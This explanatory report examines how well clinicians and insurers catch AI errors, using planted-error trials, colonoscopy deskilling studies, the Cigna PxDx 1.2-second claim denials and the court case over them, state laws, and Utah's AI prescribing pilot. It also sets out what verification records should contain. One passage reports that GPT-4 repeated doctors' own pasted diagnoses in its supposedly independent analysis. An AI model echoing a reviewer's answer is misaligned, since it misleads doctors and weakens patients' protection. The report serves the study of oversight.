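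Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that the researchers described as 96 per cent accurate. The researchers had actually set the AI's answers themselves, so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

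Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened to each recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Making people decide first is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make them think a problem through before they can rely on advice.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58 per cent of its errors there. Random guessing would have caught 50 per cent. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

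From the second block onwards, participants who decided first were less accurate after seeing the AI's answer than before, so they must have abandoned more right answers than wrong ones. They trusted the AI too much when it failed. In the first block, when the AI worked, participants had trusted it too little. They were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the AI, mostly because they rejected correct advice.

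In the last of four blocks, participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw it first. The researchers had expected deciding first to help. The difference in the last block could be chance, because the published averages and spreads are consistent with anything from a 27-point advantage for seeing the AI first to a two-point advantage for deciding first. However, the pattern over all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups. It is safer to conclude that deciding first gave no protection than that it did harm.

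Real AI failures are rarely as sudden or complete as the one in the study. The participants saw no patient and had no other clinical information, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the mismatched picture from that of the failing AI. Experience made no detectable difference to the results, so the number of students among the participants matters less than it might seem.

### Errors that nobody planted

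A language model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's own mistakes in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Some worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

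The format of the advice made a large difference. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list followed it 63 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw a step-by-step argument followed wrong advice about 30 per cent of the time, and those who saw only a diagnosis did so 25 to 31 per cent of the time. Step-by-step arguments led radiologists to accept correct advice most often, 91 to 94 per cent of the time. Only the radiologists who saw these arguments clearly outperformed those without AI, by about 12 percentage points.

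GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and the formats did not all get the same cases wrong. One or two unusually persuasive mistakes could therefore explain part of the gap.

Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study of heart tracings in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

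| Study | Wrong advice | Share that reviewers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | 20% (inexperienced), 25% (moderately experienced), 46% (very experienced) |
| Heart sounds, Schlicker and colleagues | All of the last ten answers | 58% |
| Written cases, Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 recommendations | About 62%, inferred from the averages |
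| Radiology cases, Spitzer and colleagues | 4 to 7 of 20 leading diagnoses | 20–37% with a ranked list, 69–75% with the other formats |
| Heart tracings in ordinary practice | Mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation | About 75% |

In these studies, reviewers let through between a quarter and four-fifths of the wrong advice. The true catch rate for the radiology cases may be lower than the table shows, because radiologists who rejected GPT-4's diagnosis did not always find the right one. AHRQ, the US federal agency that studies health care quality, warns that the assumption that people review AI output effectively and consistently "does not always hold true".

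Most of these figures come from artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds across controlled studies of AI oversight. One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish between the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help. This suggests little copying, but the result would have been the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot completely, so it provides little evidence about whether they would catch its mistakes.

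### Whose opinion comes first

If early AI advice fixes an idea in a doctor's mind, doctors should do better when they form their own view first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders, AI first and doctor first, with 70 American doctors and up to six written cases each. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to present its analysis alongside the doctor's, point out where they disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

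Doctors who answered first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 per cent after revising. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85 per cent, a three-point difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the analysis first did better by about nine points (confidence interval 1 to 16). The AI alone scored roughly 90 per cent, so neither group clearly outperformed it.

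The advice in this trial was mostly right, and doctors who followed it usually did better. Among those who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8 per cent. The trial therefore can't show whether doctors catch more errors by answering before or after seeing the AI's advice. Testing that would require enough wrong advice to compare how often the two groups catch it, and enough right advice to compare how often they reject it.

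Everett and colleagues also found that doctors' answers could sway the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system with the case. In a sample of those cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had not seen them. A doctor who sees her own answer repeated might reasonably take it as confirmation. To be useful as a second opinion, the AI has to finish its analysis before it receives her answer.

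Doctors who have committed to an answer can still be willing to change it, at least when the advice comes from GPT-4. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American doctors a video of a patient with chest pain and asked four questions about the patient's care. After each answer, the doctors received GPT-4's advice or put their own questions to it, and could then change their answer. Average accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent among doctors who saw a white man, and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw a Black woman.

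Much of the gain came from the first question. Only 12 per cent of the doctors initially chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62 per cent preferred a stress test within two to three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department, and many of the doctors switched. But when the researchers gave the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the most common mistake. The study used only one case and no planted errors, so it shows that doctors will revise their answers, but not that they can tell good advice from bad.

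Disuse is harder to identify. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, although GPT-4 alone did far better than either group. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* places such results in a wider pattern of physicians dismissing accurate advice in favour of their first impressions. Alternatively, many may not have known how to question the model. Everett and colleagues raised doctors' scores with a redesigned system, using the same cases and a similarly accurate model. This suggests that at least some of the earlier physicians never received the right advice in a usable form. However, Everett's doctors also had more experience with AI, which may explain part of the improvement.

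### Why errors get through

Deferring to an accurate AI is often sensible. Suppose a doctor classifies heart sounds correctly 80 per cent of the time on her own and believes that the AI is right 96 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, only the AI is right on 19.2 per cent of recordings (0.96 × 0.20), and only the doctor is right on 3.2 per cent (0.04 × 0.80). The AI is therefore right in six of every seven disagreements, so without other information she should side with it. If its accuracy has fallen to 50 per cent without her knowing, it is right in only one disagreement in five, and siding with it seriously harms patients.

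A doctor may notice that an AI is failing because she disagrees with it more often. At 96 per cent accuracy she would disagree with it about 22 times in 100 recordings, and at 50 per cent about 50 times. But she may blame her own judgement instead. In the heart-sound study, participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy hadn't dropped. Schlicker and colleagues think the advertised 96 per cent accuracy may have led participants to question themselves. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to spot a failing system, since they can follow patterns across many more patients than any one doctor sees.

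Even when the AI is working normally, its errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. If software gets 2 per cent of prescription renewals wrong, a doctor sees an average of 49 correct ones for each wrong one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* draws on psychological research to argue that routine decisions encourage quick, habitual judgements, and that people do not easily switch to slow analysis mid-task. The experiments with planted errors avoided much of this problem because reviewers met a mistake every few cases, so catch rates could be lower in practice.

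Fluent writing may make readers less careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's polished style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. It is less clear whether polish makes professionals miss more errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no studies that tested it. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a ranked list than as a step-by-step argument. Both formats were fluent and about 200 words long, so fluency and length alone don't explain the difference.

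A better explanation for missed errors is that the AI's output limits what the reviewer considers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so a radiologist picks from it and doesn't think of a sixth. In Utah's prescription pilot, if the software never asked a patient about swollen ankles, its summary contains nothing about them for the doctor to disagree with.

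Professionals also defer more as advice becomes harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and explanations do not reliably prevent this. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out. The radiology results fit this evidence, since a radiologist can check each step of an argument against the scan but has little to check in a ranking.

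Time pressure probably makes professionals miss more errors, but the trials can't show how many more. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, and participants in the heart-sound study could replay a recording as often as they liked. Both groups still missed many errors. People who approve an AI system's actions all day may also stop paying close attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls approval fatigue.

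### Whether skills fade

Reviewers who rely on AI for long enough may lose the skill they need to check it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after.

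Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of patients when working without AI. The drop was six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The comparison was not randomised, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The association remained after adjustment for age and sex, but something else may have changed at the same time. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so the missed growths may have been mostly less serious. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Perhaps the doctors looked less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to its help.

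A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment, the difference between the periods before and after AI was not significant for either group.

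The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish study's central estimate. The studies used different software and counted different growths, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did only a handful of examinations in the last phase. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable concern, but not an established effect. It would matter most for errors of omission, since a doctor who finds fewer growths on her own will presumably also find fewer of those the AI misses, though neither study measured this.

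### Remedies

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice has been studied the longest. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but neither the heart-sound study nor Everett's trial found that it improved doctors' overall results. In Everett's trial, it also added about a minute per case, or a minute and a half for doctors who followed the instructions.

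The doctor's first answer may still be useful to someone else. Once the AI for heart sounds began to fail, participants' first answers were better than their revised ones. A clinic could store the first answer and send any disagreement with the AI to another doctor, as in the design with a second independent opinion. That would prevent a doctor from abandoning a correct diagnosis unnoticed. Schlicker and colleagues add that deciding first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it didn't improve accuracy in their experiment.

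The evidence on confidence displays is more encouraging. In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. A nudge changes how people see a choice but leaves them free to choose. All the physicians received six cases, three with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

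Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The result combines all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from accepting right advice. It also doesn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The general figure seems less promising, since the advertised 96 per cent may have misled people in the heart-sound study, while a rating for each case can change with the advice.

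The traffic light is more than a nudge, because it also gives the physician a second opinion from three other AI models. The study may overstate how well it works, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice and the other models had no particular reason to share them. Different models' natural mistakes often overlap, as Kohli found with nine models, so the light could be green beside wrong advice. A hospital should test such a display on the natural errors of the system it uses.

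Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that companies put known errors into the work that reviewers check, measure how many they catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control that needs direct testing. Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert in daily work. If software makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 renewals and the clinic adds 30 invented renewals with errors in them, the doctor meets a mistake about once in 21 cases instead of once in 50, and has more reason to expect one. Airport security staff work under a similar system, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags.

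Neely reports no trial of planting errors, and the medical experiments suggest that frequent errors alone don't make reviewers catch them. In Qazi's experiment, half of the advice one group received was wrong, and the physicians still followed much of it. Reviewers probably need to know that some errors are planted and to hear promptly about those they miss. The clinic must also make sure that a fake renewal never reaches a pharmacy, and watch for doctors who become so suspicious that they refuse good renewals.

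These trials did not test smaller caseloads, the most obvious remedy. Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in which van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list four conditions for meaningful oversight: time to assess the AI's output, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Good review probably requires enough time, but the unhurried participants in the heart-sound study caught only 58 per cent of errors when the AI failed, so halving each doctor's queue is unlikely to eliminate missed errors. The extra time is more likely to help if doctors can use it to look at something the software didn't select, such as the full chart, or to phone the patient.

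Training does not fully protect physicians from AI errors. All of Qazi's physicians had learned to evaluate AI output critically, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The study had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course prevented a larger drop. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that doctors seem to benefit more from language models when they also receive AI training or a structured way of working, but this concerns the overall benefit, not how often they catch errors.

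The very experienced mammogram readers caught more than twice as many errors as the beginners, which suggests that expertise in the task itself may matter more in training than general lessons about AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that organisations rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise their own fatigue and preserve their professional skills. For a doctor who checks renewals, that could mean handling some patients from start to finish without the software, and using the patient's full record to review errors she missed.

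## What a verification record contains and proves

Reviewers often miss wrong advice, so a patient who hears that a doctor checked her renewal has good reason to ask how. The last premise of the safeguard argument is that others can find out from the record. Someone who wasn't there must be able to use it to reconstruct the review months later, when the doctor has forgotten the case and the company has replaced the software.

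### One corrected renewal

The table lists the fields of a useful record, with an invented entry for a patient whose doctor changed the software's draft.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Renewal 4471, amlodipine | Links the review to one patient and one decision |
| Model version | Renewal software 3.2, October guidelines | Shows which other cases the same fault could affect |
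| Input | Label photograph, pharmacy record, and the patient's answers, including "ankles puffy at night" | Separates bad reasoning from missing information |
| Advice as shown | "Renew 10 mg daily for 90 days. No concerns found." | Preserves what the doctor saw, since a newer version might word it differently |
| Evidence opened | Patient's answers at 09:14, pharmacy record at 09:15; label photograph not opened | Shows what the doctor could have checked |
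| Reviewer and licence | Dr Clark, Utah physician, licence active that day | Shows who answers for the decision |
| Times | Opened 09:14:08, decided 09:17:31 | Exposes reviews too short to be real |
| Decision | Override | Lets the clinic count approvals and overrides |
| Text before and after | "10 mg daily for 90 days" became "5 mg daily for 30 days, check blood pressure in two weeks" | Shows how much the doctor changed |
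| Reason for the change | "Swelling began after dose went from 5 to 10 mg in September. Likely side effect." | Lets others test her judgement |
| Later outcome | Two weeks on: swelling gone, blood pressure 128/78 | Gives evidence that doesn't depend on her opinion |

An auditor could see from this entry that the patient had told the software about her ankles. The mistake therefore didn't come from missing information, and the developers should look at how the software handles side effects. The auditor could also see that Dr Clark opened both documents her reason depends on before she made the change. Her reason is specific enough to check. If the pharmacy record shows no increase in September, the auditor should question the change, however sensible it sounds.

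The auditor could not tell whether Dr Clark read everything she opened, or whether a colleague was using her account. Nothing in the entry shows that she considered the patient's other drugs. The good outcome is evidence that her decision was right, but it isn't proof, because swelling can go down for other reasons.

One corrected case is also weak evidence of how well she reviews in general. If she had approved the 10 mg dose, the entry would have looked like hundreds of sound approvals until the patient complained. An auditor who reads only the corrections sees none of the errors that doctors missed. To find those, another doctor has to re-review a sample of the approved cases, which is possible only if the clinic has kept the input for approvals too.

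### Logs, audit trails, signatures and notes

The entry, which clinics may simply call "the log", combines four kinds of evidence. One is the system log, the software's automatic list of events, such as retrieving the pharmacy record or displaying a draft. It can show that a document appeared on the doctor's screen, but not what she thought of it.

An audit trail is a protected history of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when. Part 11, the FDA's rule on electronic records, requires secure, time-stamped audit trails for records that drug and device companies keep under the agency's regulations. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. The rule covers a factory's batch records, for example, but generally not a clinic's notes on its patients. In Dr Clark's case, an audit trail would prove that someone using her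 account changed 10 mg to 5 mg, and that nobody rewrote the reason after a complaint.

A signature shows who accepted responsibility, but it doesn't prove that anyone checked the work. The FDA's Part 11 rule requires an electronic signature to include the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. Stating the meaning is sensible because the same name could stand for any of these, but a doctor can still sign for "review" without having reviewed anything.

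A reasoned note connects the evidence to the decision. It is the only one of the four that another professional can disagree with on clinical grounds. But it is easy to fake, since a doctor can paste in last week's note or let the AI system write one. A note is therefore most convincing when the log shows that the doctor opened the evidence mentioned in the note.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

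In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, was short of vitamin D. Cigna, which administered his insurance plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying in a letter that the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, signed the letter. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that the director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

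The first letter had a signature but gave only a vague reason. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial and gave a more specific reason, which was that his records showed no previously documented deficiency. This was circular, since he needed the test to document the deficiency, but at least he could see what was wrong with it. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid.

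Cigna had processed the claim with PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compares the code for a test with the diagnosis codes for which Cigna considers that test necessary. If they match, Cigna pays. If they don't, a medical director signs the denial. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that doesn't use AI, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically approves payment for 94 per cent of the claims it checks. PxDx is still a useful test case for records of AI review, because a doctor signs a decision that software has proposed.

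According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 at a time took ten seconds.

An average this low limits how much checking the doctors could have done. Spending 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 claims takes 100 hours. If a real review takes at least a minute, 100 hours is enough for 6,000 reviews, so at most 2 per cent of the claims could have had one, even if the doctors spent no time on the rest. Someone without medical expertise or access to the patients' files can work this out.

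Timing data can't show how many of the denials were wrong. A mismatched code may be a good reason not to pay, and Cigna points out that the patient's doctor can resubmit the claim with an updated code. Appeals don't show how many were wrong either, because Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The field for the later outcome would therefore be empty for most claims.

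Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the PxDx system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed its denials. Testimony from former staff matters because the timing data alone can't rule out a brief glance at each claim.

Long review times prove much less than short ones. An average of four minutes could mean that the doctor read each file carefully, left files open while answering email, or spent an hour on one file and signed off 14 others with a click each. Even careful reading doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, since the unhurried participants in the heart-sound study still missed many. An insurer could also raise its recorded times by making its software wait three minutes before activating the "deny" button.

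### What followed in court and in state law

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They argued that their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, but that software called PxDx had decided instead. Cigna replied that its doctors had made the decisions using PxDx, and that this met the plans' condition.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that defence in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision could not reasonably mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a competent licensed professional to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. On that point, he reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request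 allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

At this stage a judge assumes that most of the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna broke the law. The judge dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He allowed some of the patients to pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plans' terms and had violated California's unfair competition law.

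Cigna's records helped determine who could sue over PxDx. A company medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of the system, but they had no evidence to contradict her. The judge therefore found that PxDx had not handled those three people's claims, so they could not challenge its use.

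Randall Rentsch had a letter mentioning PxDx, about an insurance claim that Cigna denied in 2018. He said he had learned of the practice only from ProPublica. The judge dismissed his unfair-competition claim as too late because Cigna had already disclosed in the letter that PxDx reviewed his case. His claim about the plan's terms survived. A patient can lose a legal claim because the company has no record of using the software on her, or because it disclosed that use years earlier in a letter that meant nothing to her at the time.

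The case has moved slowly since then. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides asked for more time, proposing that written arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

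States have been writing rules about who may deny a claim. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that seven states passed laws in 2026 on insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions, and that lawsuits over automated denials helped put the issue on the agenda. An earlier California law took effect in January 2025, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

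For an auditor, the most useful of these laws are those that specify what the reviewer must examine. *California SB 1120* (2024) requires the professional who decides whether care is necessary to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Washington requires reviewers of prior authorisation requests to consider the same three things (The National Law Review, *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws*, 2026). If an insurer's log shows that a doctor opened none of this information before denying a request, the state has strong evidence of a violation.

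Other provisions identify the reviewer but reveal little about the review. California insurers must give the treating physician the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. Washington insurers must disclose that person's credentials and specialties. Washington also collects the percentage of prior authorisation denials made with the help of AI, which will show how widely insurers use AI but not whether anyone checked its output.

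Cigna insists that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm, so legal definitions matter. A law limited to "artificial intelligence" might not cover a system that only matches codes. California's law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool". Arizona's legislators began with a bill focused on AI, but according to the American Medical Association, the final version simply requires a medical director to review each denial individually. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* summary says the director must also exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The rule took effect in July 2026 and applies regardless of what the insurer calls its software.

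Colorado comes closest to requiring a verification record. From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) requires insurers that use AI to review requests for care to ensure the system produces and keeps audit logs and other documentation showing compliance with the law. Among other things, the law requires a competent licensed professional to review and approve any denial on medical grounds that rests on the AI's output. Insurers must also tell regulators how they will maintain the logs and documentation. But the law doesn't specify which fields the records must contain or how long insurers must keep them, so an insurer might try to comply by recording only a name, a time and the word "approved".

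### How long professionals must keep the evidence

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period, mostly for records the software generates. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisations that use them. Other laws can require longer retention. These duties start on the same dates as the Act's rules on human oversight, in December 2027 or August 2028.

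Article 12 specifically requires the log to identify who verified a result only for certain systems that recognise people remotely by their bodily features. A hospital's log of its diagnostic software could therefore be complete without recording what the radiologist checked. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short compared with the time disputes take. Rentsch sued more than five years after Cigna denied his claim, by which time a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them.

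Some American judges have asked lawyers for a certificate instead. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers appearing before him to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft their filings or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Lawyers filed the certificate when they joined the case, so it recorded only a promise to check. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a certificate for individual filings but dropped it in 2024. That certificate, too, would have contained only a signature and a statement of what it meant. A list of the cases cited, showing who looked up each one and when, would be better evidence and would take a few more minutes.

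Auditors of US public companies have the most demanding rule of the three professions. Standard AS 1215 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, their regulator, requires documentation that lets an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand what work the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded, as well as who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. Firms keep the file for seven years. Anyone who adds to it after its completion date must record the date, their name and the reason. The standard was not written for AI, but if an auditor relies on an AI system's reading of a contract, a note that "AI review found no exceptions" plainly does not meet the documentation requirement.

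Hospitals may lack even a routine for using such records. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the software after launch. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live, which goes further than the finding, because researchers who write up a new tool may leave out the hospital's routine monitoring, and 12 studies are a small sample. The finding is still worrying, because a hospital learns nothing from good logs unless somebody has the job of reading them. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who in an organisation monitors what and who can intervene.

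### What recording costs

A complete record contains details that clients would rather keep private. Dr Clark's entry includes a patient's symptoms, drugs and blood pressure, and a lawyer's equivalent might reveal a client's weakest argument. A clinic can reduce the risk by storing links to the patient's chart instead of copies. But charts change, and if someone adds a drug on Tuesday, the link no longer shows what Dr Clark saw on Monday. A dated copy with tightly restricted access is more reliable for an audit, but it carries a greater privacy risk. California and Colorado also forbid insurers to use patient data beyond its stated purpose, so an insurer that wants to train its software on reviewers' corrections may need to state that purpose in advance.

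Managers can also use the record to hurry the reviewers. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. For other kinds of review, its dashboards in early 2022 listed handling times, such as four minutes for a prior authorisation and four and a half for a decision on a hospital discharge. In a ProPublica article, former Cigna medical director Debby Day recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do the cases properly in four minutes. The same kind of monitoring produced the times that exposed the 1.2-second reviews. An organisation could show individual timings only to its auditors and give managers team totals, which would still reveal an average of 1.2 seconds.

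Doctors also have reason to fear that a patient's lawyer will read the record. A doctor looks careless if the log shows that she opened the pharmacy record and approved the wrong dose anyway, and worse if she never opened it. She may respond by opening every document for a second or writing notes so general that nobody can fault them. But a good record also protects a careful doctor, especially one who overrode the software for a sound reason and still had a bad outcome. Under Utah's draft liability rule, a doctor's defence would depend on what the system had shown her, which a stored copy of the screen could prove. Deleting records early would protect careless reviewers and deprive careful ones of evidence they need.

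Finally, reviewers may fill in the record without thinking. Many systems offer a menu of reason codes because they are quick to click and easy to count. Suppose doctors override 1,000 renewals, 50 of them because of a drug interaction, and choose from a menu of five codes. If they click at random 30 per cent of the time, about 95 overrides will carry the interaction code, but only 38 of those will involve an interaction. Developers who relied on the code to find interactions would mostly review unrelated cases and would miss the 12 interactions filed under other codes.

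A short written reason is harder to give at random, and it doesn't take much time if the clinic asks for it selectively. If a doctor reviews 1,000 renewals and overrides 40, a one-minute note on each override takes 40 minutes in total, while a note on every renewal would take nearly 17 hours. The clinic could also ask for notes on 50 random approvals, chosen after the doctor has decided so that she doesn't know in advance which ones she will have to explain. Those notes would take another 50 minutes.

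## What verification records reveal about AI errors

A clinic that keeps good records can count how often its doctors accepted the software's advice, how often they changed it, and why. Regulators and hospitals will mostly rely on these totals to decide whether a system needs less review. But the totals don't distinguish errors that reviewers missed from sound advice, so the last premise of the safeguard argument depends on whether anyone can work out how many errors were missed. Utah has published enough of its figures for someone to attempt this.

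### Utah's first five months

Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the software went live in January 2026. Doctors are meant to check every renewal before release in the first phase, every renewal after release in the second, and a monthly sample in the third. Under the agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors in the first two phases assess whether the decision was clinically appropriate, whether the software took an accurate history and screened properly for drug interactions, and how well it assessed symptoms. The third phase adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of outcomes.

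Sources differ on when the first phase ends. The agreement and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a JAMA Health Forum article, both put the end at 250 patients. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would review 250 decisions in each class of drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains on its FAQ page that it changed the rule. The pilot was going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval.

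The change makes the first phase much longer. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and eye medicines. If the new groups follow those classes, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions one by one before every group has finished the first phase. Glaucoma drops could stay under full review long after blood-pressure tablets have left it.

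The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the software but sets no minimum rate, while later pilots do set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health, another company with renewal software, needs more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. The newest pilots, which cover acne treatment and physical therapy, require 95 per cent agreement.

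In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The table applies the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare and in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* to a hypothetical 1,000 requests. Fierce Healthcare reports that the real sample was small but gives no count.

| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
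|---|---|---|
| The software recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| – The first doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| – The first doctor wanted more information, but a second approved | About 6% | 43 |
| – Neither doctor approved | About 3% | 22 |
| The software escalated the case | 28% of requests | 280 |
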